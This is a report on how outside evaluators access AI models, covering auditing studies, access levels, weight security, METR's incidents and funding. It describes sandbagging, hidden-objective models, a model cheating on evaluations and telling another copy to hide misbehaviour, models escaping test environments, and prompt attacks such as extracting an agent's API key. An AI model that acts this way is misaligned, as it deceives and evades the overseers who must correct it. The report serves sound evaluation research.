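Researchers who receive activations can read them or change them. To read them, researchers usually train a probe to recognize an internal pattern. Another common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features that people can interpret more easily, such as one that is active when the text is about recipes. Researchers can also strengthen or remove a pattern and see whether the model's answers change, which helps show whether the pattern causes the behavior.

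Casper and colleagues illustrate the benefit of deeper access with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model adjusts its answers to the user's politics. With prompts alone, the auditor can only collect examples and look for signs of pandering. With access to the model's internals, the auditor could also test whether a classifier can tell from them if the user claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no classifier could, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander in this way.

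That favorable result is unlikely, though. A model that has just read "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly carry that information in its activations, because it uses the conversation to write its reply. If the auditor's classifier finds the information, that shows only that the model could pander. If it finds nothing, the classifier may be too weak. Either way, the auditor would still need to change the relevant activations or compare answers to learn whether the model does pander.

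Gradients show how a small change to any number in the model or its input would change the output. Testers can use them to search systematically for inputs that cause failures. This is harder with text than with images because testers can't change a word by a tiny amount. Even so, Casper and colleagues point out that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running a gradient search on an open model and then using the results against these closed models.

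With the full weights, researchers can run any of these methods for as long as they like, on a version the company cannot change or withdraw. Researchers could also leak the model, which is the main reason companies rarely share weights. Casper and colleagues call it "de facto white-box" access when testers can run any method on the model but cannot copy its weights.

### Two blind tests of detection

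*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its true abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, and a second team had to identify which were sandbagging. Two performed below their ability on some tests. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were meant to mislead the second team.

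In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly labeling all three honest models as sandbagging. In the second phase, they had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models. Fine-tuning exposed the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, which is worse than chance.

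The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, nevertheless judged white-box methods "significantly more promising" than black-box ones, because the probes indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tests, while transcripts and prompting led to most of the false accusations. But the honest models had unusual habits that also set off the probes, and the investigators found the scores hard to interpret. Researchers need to know what scores honest models get before they can learn much from a probe's score.

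Fine-tuning worked much better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration from the same test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved honest models too. An evaluator measuring a model's capability can therefore fine-tune it and use the higher score, without deciding whether the model was sandbagging. Demonstrations from other tests did not have this effect, so the evaluator needs correct answers for the test being used. The study had one team of investigators and ten models, including five from a practice round, so it cannot give reliable detection rates.

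In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found stronger evidence for prompting. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the behavior in each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any of the ten guesses was right.

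| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Simple changes to how the agent prompts the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same changes, with a helper model that writes many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Changing activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked through prompts. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples of the behavior. The best prompt-based tools also lost most of their advantage on the most difficult models.

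This result is limited evidence against the idea that reading a model's internals generally finds more. The investigator was an AI agent (Claude Haiku 4.5), and it often failed to use a tool or to draw the right conclusion from the tool's output. Some tools produced accurate clues when the researchers tested them separately but didn't improve the agent's results, so human experts might have done better with them. The successful tools required more control over the model than many customers have. One let the agent write the beginning of the model's answer, and another let it remove the chat format. A company could offer outside testers these functions without revealing anything about the model's internals.

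### Training data and internal records

Non-public information is a separate kind of deeper access, because a company can share it without giving any further access to the model itself. Charnock and colleagues divide it into training data, deployment plans, safeguards and internal test results. Knowing what is in the training data helps testers predict what the model may have learned, and internal test results can show them which dangers the company has not examined.

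*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* provides the clearest example of the value of training data. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about 52 invented errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. According to one document, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these errors, and it also exploited others without further training. It put chocolate in unsuitable recipes but did not give the real reason. Four teams who knew nothing about this training had to find the cause.

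Three teams had the model and a sample of its training data, and all three succeeded by finding the documents about the errors. The team limited to an API failed, but it lacked both the data and access to the model's internals, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. Anthropic nevertheless called the training data crucial in its post of the same name (2025).

The fastest team found the documents after one researcher had worked with a sparse autoencoder for 90 minutes. Anthropic later found that searching for training documents with a similar meaning worked equally well, so this was less of a success for interpretability than it first seemed. When the researchers began with a recipe, the search returned only other recipes, while the autoencoder also revealed active features about reward-model errors. By turning these features on and off, the researchers could show that the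 features caused the model to add chocolate.

Real faults may be much harder to trace than this one, which a small set of documents fully explained. A real model might acquire a bad tendency from millions of unrelated examples. The teams also differed in size and experience, and Anthropic advised against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance.

### Questions that need only prompts

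Many questions are about the product people use, such as how often a shop's AI assistant denies a fault in an item, or whether it treats two groups of customers differently. A team should answer these by testing the released version with its filters on. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, partly because its results accurately reflect how the system behaves in practice. Black-box tests also work whatever the model's internal design, and they carry fewer risks than deeper access.

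Prompts can also reveal behavior that a model does not admit to. In the *AuditBench* experiments, flattery and self-promotion appeared in ordinary replies, and the agent reliably found them through chat alone. It makes sense for researchers to start with prompts and ask for deeper access when a result is ambiguous, for example when a low score could reflect either inability or sandbagging. The company then has to respond quickly, because a team with five days can't spend three negotiating for fine-tuning access.

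### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine their three categories (access to the model, information and time) into levels, each of which includes everything in the level below. They relate these levels to the standards in the European Union's code of practice.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought and the option to turn off filters | Topics in the training data; the model's standing instructions and tools; the company's statements about its own tests; details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
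| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the tester's data, control over sampling, log-probabilities, responses of the filters | Detailed settings and descriptions of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Full activations and gradients, fine-tuning toward a goal the tester defines, full access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, rules for staff access | More than 20 business days |

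Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability and AL3 for still larger ones. They think companies could clearly provide AL2 today. Even AL1 is demanding by current standards. It includes helpful-only versions and raw reasoning, which they class as black-box access because the tester still sees only text. Most of the testing periods companies have disclosed would also fall short of 20 business days.

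Deeper access helps little when evaluators are short of time. Charnock and colleagues observe that evaluators usually need more time to use additional forms of access, and are unlikely to get through extensive documents in a brief test. Fine-tuning, for example, typically requires carefully chosen settings, which developers may spend weeks or months finding, according to Casper and colleagues. An outside team with one week could spend all of it on a setup that trains badly, then wrongly conclude that the model has no hidden ability. If the company shares its own code and settings, the team can begin useful work much sooner. The sandbagging investigators prepared most of their methods before the timed investigation began, and 160 person-hours still weren't enough for them to classify the models correctly.

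### What METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol could and could not settle

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what a skilled evaluator could do with roughly AL1-type access. METR had the railfree version and the raw chain of thought, but did not list log-probabilities, fine-tuning or activations among the access it received.

METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on whether it counted cheating as failure or success. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup. A run in which the model cheats does not show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Excluding these runs did not solve the problem, because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

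More access to the model might have narrowed this range, but probably not by itself. The raw chain of thought could show that a model had found an honest solution before it cheated. Fine-tuning a model against cheating could show how well it does without cheating, though it might also learn to cheat less visibly. Neither would help with METR's shortage of reliable tasks at the top of the range, and researchers would still have to decide what should count as success, whatever access they had.

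METR based its main conclusion on further benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. From these, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks, and so did not believe it would enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI's internal results were more useful for this question than METR's own measurement, but relying on them made the conclusion less independent of the company.

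Internal records also helped METR assess alignment. OpenAI told METR about incidents during internal use, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that such faults were fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported them, which suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious ones. But if a later model shows far fewer faults, METR will not know whether training removed them or taught the model to evade monitoring. METR thinks evaluators cannot check this in an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

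## How can companies give deep access without losing model weights or trade secrets?

Companies can give most kinds of deep access while keeping the weights on their own machines. Researchers send prompts or code to the model, and the company controls what comes back. This protects weights better than it protects trade secrets. A large model's weights can fill a terabyte, so a company can make them very hard to steal by limiting how much data leaves its servers. But a description of how the company trained the model may fit on one page, and a researcher who reads it will remember much of it.

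### What companies fear and what has happened

Meta's LLaMA is the clearest case of weights leaking after a company gave researchers access. Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and someone published the full weights on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network, as Hurel and colleagues recount. Meta could not stop the files from spreading because the researchers had their own copies. Hurel and colleagues cite no case of an evaluator taking the weights of a model that stayed on the developer's servers.

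People can also use a restricted model without authorization even if they never obtain its weights. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a few people in a private online chat had reached Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess where the model was. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor. The company could end that access by closing the route, but it could not have recalled stolen weights.

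Even ordinary API access can reveal a small part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. They also learned the models' width, which is often related to total size, but nearly all of each model stayed secret. The attack relied on APIs that returned log-probabilities or let users make chosen words more likely, functions that safety researchers also want. OpenAI approved the extraction beforehand, and both OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make it harder.

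A rival can also train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this by querying OpenAI's API on a large scale. After the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, senior American officials called distillation "stealing", but Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* pointed out that nobody knew how much of Kimi's ability came from it. Raw reasoning might help a rival more than answers alone. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reported a security firm's claim that a flaw at OpenAI had let researchers move reasoning traces between models, which the firm said could make distillation cheaper. Distillation is a reason to be careful with raw reasoning, but refusing access to researchers would not prevent it, because paying customers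 can collect answers too.

Models with fewer safeguards have caused documented harm during a company's own tests. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had reduced refusals for cybersecurity requests so that OpenAI could measure their abilities, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. Anthropic also reported three incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which affected three outside organizations, and reviewed them with its evaluation partner, Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* called for standards on internet access during such tests. The documented danger is that a model gets out of the test environment. None of these accounts describes a researcher deliberately misusing a reduced-safeguard version, so that risk is still conjecture.

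Evaluators could also pass one company's know-how to its rivals, since some work with several competing companies. Hurel and colleagues' study gives no example of an outside evaluator doing this. Its closest case involves an insider, a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers.

### A research API

With a research API, the company approves a researcher and issues an access key with extra permissions. The researcher sends prompts, settings or a fine-tuning dataset. The company's servers do the computation and return text, log-probabilities or answers from a fine-tuned copy of the model. The fine-tuned copy stays on the servers. The company can log every request and cancel the key at any time.

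This keeps the weights about as safe as they are with ordinary customers, but researchers can use only the functions the company has built. The company can usually read their test questions as well, which is a problem if it might later train the model on them.

Bucknall and Trager did the first detailed study of what such an API should offer. They distinguished five kinds of access: sampling answers, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and receiving related material such as training data or earlier checkpoints. They then recorded the access used in 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. The table shows how researchers accessed the models studied in those papers, and which access mattered most in each field.

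| Field | Papers | Own organization's model | API | Open model | Several routes | Most important access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 19 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | Fine-tuning; related models that differ in size or training |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Sampling, preferably with fine-tuning |
| Interpretability | 25 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | Inspecting and modifying weights and activations |
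| Robustness | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Fine-tuning and gradients |

No alignment or interpretability paper in the sample relied on an API alone. The papers show what access researchers used, which may differ from what they needed, because projects that nobody could carry out were never written up. The search also started from the publications of five AI organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so the sample probably overrepresents researchers who could study their employer's models.

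Seven of the 12 researchers interviewed, all mainly academics, said access often decided whether a project went ahead. Eight said APIs lacked important information about the models. Bucknall and Trager describe one writer who attributed a model's odd behavior to a particular training method and learned only after publication that the developer had not used that method on the model.

They proposed adding five things to ordinary sampling: more information about each model, log-probabilities with a choice of sampling methods, versions that stay available, fine-tuning, and families of models that differ in only one respect, such as size. Researchers who were trusted more would get access to more sensitive functions, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide who qualified. They left out inspecting and modifying model internals because this was too sensitive and the methods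 were too immature. The proposal would therefore have done little for interpretability, the largest field in their sample.

Companies have since implemented parts of this proposal. OpenAI sells several forms of fine-tuning, and in February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted cybersecurity researchers more permissive models. METR's access for particular evaluations has gone beyond the proposal. Some functions have become harder to get because OpenAI and Google tightened their APIs after the work by Carlini and colleagues.

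### Sending code to the company

Researchers can study a model's internals without receiving them if the company runs their code. Bucknall and Trager describe one such proposal from OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. The company gives the researcher a mock version of the system with none of the real contents. The researcher writes and debugs code on the mock version, then sends it to the company. The company can then check the code for attempts to copy data, run it on the real model and check the results before returning them.

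Limiting the size of the results that leave a company's servers makes it much harder to steal a model's weights. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. If the company lets out ten megabytes a day, copying the weights would take 100,000 days, or about 274 years.

The same limit would block most raw activations. If the model has 100 layers that each produce 10,000 numbers, and each number takes two bytes, the activations for a single token take two megabytes. But a probe that reads one layer needs only about 20 kilobytes, and the rate at which it detects lies is a single number. The three-person team that wants to know whether a model deceives its users could train and test such a probe without seeing any activations. That also protects the weights. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximately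 infer the weights.

Size limits do not protect facts about the model's design. One interviewed researcher thought it possible to map where a model handles certain information without disclosing the underlying numbers. Another objected that this would still reveal the number and size of the model's parts.

Exploratory work is also harder, because interpretability researchers often need to look at many examples before they know what to test. If each check takes the company two working days, a team with twenty days gets ten rounds, and it has to wait for the next round to follow up a surprising result. Researchers also have to trust that the company ran the code on the right model and returned the results unchanged.

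### Secure enclaves and other private computation

A secure enclave can reduce this need for trust. It is a protected part of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory, so even the machine's operator should be unable to read it. It also produces a signed record of the code it is running. Before an evaluation, the company and the evaluator would agree on what code the enclave will run and which results it may release. They would then check the signed record to confirm that the enclave is running that code. Next, the company would send in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator would send in the encrypted test questions. The enclave would run the tests and release only the agreed results.

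The evaluator would test the model without seeing its weights or showing the company the questions. If the record included a digital fingerprint of the weights, the evaluator could also confirm that two rounds of testing used the same version.

However, an enclave releases whatever results the evaluator and the company have agreed on, even if those results reveal too much. For example, it will release every activation if they agree to that. Attackers may also learn something from the enclave's timing or power use. And researchers would find it hard to debug code when they can't see what it is doing. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves but don't report a case where one was used to evaluate a frontier model.

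Other techniques solve narrower problems. Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that nobody can tell whether a particular record was in a dataset. It suits questions about training data, such as how much of it concerns pathogens, but it does not hide a model's weights. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but it is currently far too slow for a frontier model.

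### Working at the company

A company can also bring researchers to its offices, as Anthropic did with METR. Researchers pass a background check and work on company computers connected to the internal network. The company logs each session, blocks copying to outside devices and reviews any notes or results before researchers take them out. Researchers can explore freely, ask staff about unexpected results and change plans within minutes.

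Working on site protects weights well, because the researcher never holds a copy outside the company's systems. It offers little protection for know-how, since people remember what they see and hear. Companies therefore rely on confidentiality agreements, which also limit what the researcher can publish. The arrangement suits a few people who can spend weeks in one place. The three-person team may have other jobs, live in another country, or be unable to bring its own software. Working beside company staff every day could also make it harder to criticize them.

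### The 2026 study of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues tried to match protections to risks in a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including evaluators and staff from AI companies. Google supported the study, which covered closed models and left out government regulators.

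The main result is a matrix that rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means the harm would be much more difficult without that access, a medium rating means the access helps, and a low rating means it contributes only slightly or indirectly. Part of the matrix appears below, with a dash where the experts gave no rating.

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
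|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues consider changing a model's internals the riskiest type of access overall. But they rate fine-tuning together with direct editing of the weights, which probably overstates the risk of a fine-tuning API. Tampering harms other users only if the altered model reaches them, and a company can give the researcher a separate copy and delete it afterward. The ratings are also expert judgments, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and they accept that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most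 of their real examples involve criminals, contractors or employees and have nothing to do with model evaluations.

The matrix also covers stolen credentials and access that continues after a project ends, which increase the risk of every other type of access. Companies can reduce both by issuing credentials that expire automatically, requiring hardware security keys and checking an evaluator's security before granting access. None of these measures limits what researchers study, but some of the study's other suggestions could make research worse. An evaluator that has to destroy its data, for example, may be unable to check a disputed result a year later.

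Hurel and colleagues recommend (1) common terms for levels of access, matched to the needs of each kind of evaluation; (2) shared standards for granting, monitoring and ending access, and for reporting incidents; and (3) regular revision of the matrix as companies and evaluators collect data on real incidents. Their own study shows why common terms are needed. They adopt the levels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but place the raw chain of thought in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues include it in AL1. A company and an evaluator could therefore agree to "AL1 access" but differ on whether it includes the raw chain of thought.

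### METR's two security incidents

Attackers may find an evaluator easier to break into than an AI company. METR's experience is useful evidence because few evaluators have published anything similar. In February, METR (2026) described its precautions, which include referring to unreleased models by animal codenames and letting only the people working on an evaluation see the model's answers. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that spring.

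In March, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. A fault in the app, which the researcher had built with AI, silently turned the login off. An attacker got an agent to reveal its API key and used it to spend about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive data.

METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations involve heavy usage and often produce strange errors. The developer had also given METR free credits, so nobody saw a rising bill, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key. A company that gives researchers large amounts of credit should include limits or alerts. METR has since added alerts where it can.

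In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models tried to trick METR's staff and searched its public systems for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public website for viewing test transcripts. The database should have held only data on public models, but it also contained some sensitive model output. An independent security researcher found and reported the fault. METR believes the attackers did not find it and that nobody took sensitive data in either incident.

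This is METR's own account, although an outside security firm confirmed its findings about the first incident. METR's separation of sensitive and ordinary work helped in March, when the stolen key gave access only to public models. It worked less well in May because someone had already put sensitive data in the wrong place. The theft of one of METR's keys to hidden reasoning or to models without safeguards would have been far more serious.

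METR has since hired a security lead and isolated its public systems from its internal ones. A three-person team could hardly do the same, so a company that wants to work with small teams has good reason to keep sensitive data on its own servers.

### Open models as a substitute

Releasing a model's weights gives researchers the deepest access and lets them study the model without asking permission or revealing their plans. But the developer permanently loses control of the model. For example, the creator of WormGPT, a tool for phishing and malware, claimed to have made it by fine-tuning an open model on malicious data.

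Developers of closed models rarely accept that trade for their best systems, so many researchers study open models instead. A third of the papers that Bucknall and Trager examined used only open models. But large open models are expensive to run. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up 800 gigabytes. That would fill ten processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model takes additional memory.

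The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, spreads this cost by running large open models on shared machines. Researchers send code that specifies which activations to read or change, and the service runs it and returns the results. A company would need to do something similar to run outsiders' code on a closed model. The service has less to protect, though, because anyone can already download its models' weights.

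Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models trail closed ones in ability by about four months. In 2023, a researcher told Bucknall and Trager that large open models struggled to remember which variable name stood for which word, which GPT-4 did easily. The researcher wondered whether it was worth studying how a model does something it can't do reliably. This is less of a problem when the gap is four months, except for abilities that have just appeared in the newest closed models.

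An open model and a closed model with similar abilities may work differently. Their developers may have used different training data, designs and methods for discouraging deception. If one developer penalized suspicious reasoning during training and the other did not, a study of the open model's chain of thought could give a misleading picture of the closed one. Even an open model trained on a closed model's answers may produce similar text through different internal steps. Some results carry over, as the attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 did, but researchers could confirm this only by trying the attacks on those models.

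A lie-detecting probe trained on an open model would not work on a closed one, because the two models' activations differ in number and meaning, so the three-person team would have to train a new probe. It could still use the open model to choose examples, debug its code and measure how often the method wrongly flags an honest model as lying. It could then ask the company to run the finished code on the closed model and return only the new probe's scores.

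## What does independent testing cost, and who can pay for it without losing independence?

A standard test of a public model can cost a few thousand dollars in API charges, which many small teams could raise. Salaries cost much more, and API credits don't cover them. Donors, governments and the AI companies themselves can all pay for an evaluator's work, but company money creates a conflict of interest. Refusing that money doesn't remove the conflict entirely, because an evaluator may still depend on a company for free use of its models.

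### A worked budget

Suppose the three-person team gives a model 500 tasks to complete in steps as an agent. It runs each task five times because the model may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Each run uses 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, at an assumed price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2,500 runs × 200,000 tokens = 500 million tokens | $2,000 |
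| Output | 2,500 runs × 20,000 tokens = 50 million tokens | $1,000 |
| Total | 2,500 runs at $1.20 each | $3,000 |

A $1,000 credit grant pays for 833 runs, enough to try every task once and two thirds of them a second time. One pass measures the model's success rate on these tasks with a standard error of up to 2.2 percentage points, and five passes reduce this to at most 1.0 point. If a new model scores three points higher than an old one, a team that can afford only one pass for each may not be able to tell the improvement from chance. Five passes for each would give a much clearer answer but cost $6,000 in total.

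Trial runs and mistakes add to the cost. Trying four versions of the instructions on 100 tasks costs $480. If the team finds a fault in its tests after a full run, repeating the run costs another $3,000. A full run of the older model for comparison brings the study's total to $9,480.

Long tasks cost far more because an agent usually has to reread its whole transcript at every step. A run in the budget above could consist of 500 tokens of instructions and 20 steps of 1,000 output tokens each. With 200 steps, output grows tenfold, to 200,000 tokens, but input grows a hundredfold, to 20 million. Each run then costs $84, and the full test $210,000. Discounts for repeated text can reduce this considerably, as can shortening the transcript, but the cost still tends to grow faster than the length of the task.

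In September 2026, Epoch AI tried AI models on 68 open mathematical problems, spending up to $300 per attempt and over $220,000 in total. Trying every problem once at the full $300 would cost $20,400, so the total equals almost eleven such rounds.

### Why bills rise while prices fall

Gundlach and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the cost of running benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) was rising 3- to 18-fold a year. They also found that the price of any fixed level of performance was falling. Benchmark costs can rise while that price falls because the best model changes from year to year.

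Suppose this year's best model solves 40% of a benchmark and costs $3,000 to test. A year later, a smaller model gets the same score for $600. The new best model solves 70%, but testing it costs $12,000 because it reasons for longer and takes more steps. The cost of getting a 40% score has fallen by four fifths, while the cost of testing the best model has quadrupled. A business that needs only last year's ability saves money, but safety evaluators usually have to pay the higher cost because they want to know what the newest model can do.

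Anthropic's standard grant has not kept up with this trend. It was about $1,000 in Stein-Perlman's list of July 2024 and still $1,000 in March 2026. If costs tripled each year, which is the low end of the estimate, tests of the best model that cost $1,000 in July 2024 would have cost about $6,200 by March 2026.

### Computing, staff and security

A team studying an open model's activations needs processors, which API credits don't cover. Two rented machines with eight processors each could hold the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, they would cost about $23,000 for 20 days of continuous use. An 8-billion-parameter model like the one Che and colleagues studied can run on a single processor, which would cost $1,440 for the same period. A team with little money therefore has a strong reason to study small models, even if it would rather learn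 about large ones.

Some nonprofits can afford much more. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave Epoch AI $600,000 in July 2026 for its computing budget alone, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. Universities find it harder to compete. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety research shifting toward AI companies and toward nonprofits that have more resources than universities and can move faster.

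For most small studies, staff cost more than computing. If each member of the three-person team costs $150,000 a year, including overheads, three months of their work costs $112,500, about twelve times the $9,480 in API charges. Even a tenfold increase in the standard credit grant would leave most of the study's cost unfunded.

AI companies also make staff more expensive to hire by competing for the same people. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, noted that median salaries for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics range from $80,000 to $124,000, and that Anthropic pays an entry-level research economist nearly three times as much. He thought access to what happens inside the companies might tempt experts even more than the money.

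Money doesn't always solve a shortage of researchers. METR said in its *June 2026 progress report* that donors' support had helped it hire researchers from top PhD programs and an experienced chief operating officer. But by September, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, was saying METR struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

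Security adds costs that don't shrink with the size of the team. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes sorting information into six levels of confidentiality, but three people who share all their work can't separate information this way. Hiring a security lead, as METR has, would add a fourth salary. These costs matter most for teams that want unreleased models or versions with reduced safeguards, since a team that tests only public models has much less to protect.

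### What the credit programs offer

The Future of Life Institute compared seven companies' support for outside safety researchers in July 2025. The table combines its findings with the terms Anthropic published in March 2026.

| Company | Support | Who can apply | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1,000 in API credits, more in rare cases | Researchers on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Public models only; usual usage policy applies |
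| OpenAI | Up to $1,000 in API credits | Safety and alignment researchers | Usual usage policies apply |
| Google DeepMind | Mentors for MATS, a research training program; no credits listed | Applicants to MATS | None listed |
| Meta, DeepSeek, xAI, Zhipu AI | None found | – | – |

Apart from Anthropic's terms, these entries are more than a year old, and "none found" does not prove that a company gave nothing. For example, METR's *Featured Research* page lists xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens. An established evaluator can privately arrange free use of a model even when other researchers have no program to apply to.

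Companies have occasionally offered larger sums. OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants provided $10 million for technical safety research in 2023, and in July 2024 Anthropic offered to fund outsiders to develop new evaluations. Such grants can pay for staff, but both programs were one-off, so a team could not plan on another.

Mentoring helps people starting out, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind supply many of the mentors for MATS. Anthropic also runs its own fellowship. But places are scarce. Transformer reported in December 2025 that applications to MATS had grown about twentyfold in three years and that admission was nearly as competitive as Harvard's.

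Anthropic reviews applications for credits on the first Monday of each month. It sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and does not reply to the researchers it rejects. A monthly review is too slow for someone who wants to test a new model in its first days, although Anthropic points out that applicants can buy credits while they wait. A research program can apply once and share the credits among its members, but a standard grant split among twenty people gives each of them $50.

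The usage policy is a bigger obstacle for some kinds of research. Anthropic takes action when the share of an account's prompts that violate its policy reaches a threshold, and the program gives no exemption for attempts to get past a model's safeguards. A study of how often a model refuses dangerous requests could reach that threshold just by sending them. Anthropic directs researchers who try to bypass safeguards to its bug bounty program, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption, but those who know nobody at the company can't, however good their proposals are.

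The credits don't cover fine-tuning. Anthropic offers some retired models through a separate form, which could help a team repeat an old experiment, but the team pays the standard price.

Public computing programs, such as the National AI Research Resource pilot in the United States and the AI Research Resource in the UK, allocate time on shared machines. Computing time is more useful than API credits for studying an open model's internals, but it doesn't give researchers a closed model's weights or pay for an evaluator's staff. For closed models, the European Union's code of practice calls on developers whose models could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access for testing, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) noted.

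### Does free usage create a conflict of interest?

A $1,000 grant for a public model probably has little influence on what a researcher publishes, because if the company refuses the next application, the researcher can buy the same tokens at list price. Large amounts of free usage are harder to give up. METR uses "significant free tokens" for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An attacker using a stolen METR key spent $600,000 in credits, which gives some idea of the amounts involved.

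METR has disclosed that its free computing and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A well-funded evaluator could pay to use public models instead of accepting free tokens. It could not do the same for unreleased models, because companies do not sell access to them at any list price.

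METR takes no payment from companies for its risk assessments. Its income comes mainly from donations by foundations, individuals and pooled funds, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay out commitments over several years, but the new money makes METR less dependent on any single source.

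METR has also become stricter about whose money it takes. Its founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual AI company employees, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these donations below half of its funding. According to its *Why donate?* page, METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies.

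Despite these rules, some critics doubt that METR is independent, because it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. One of them is David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but this doesn't address personal ties. METR has disclosed that it works from a research center that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR tries to balance these ties against the skills a project needs.

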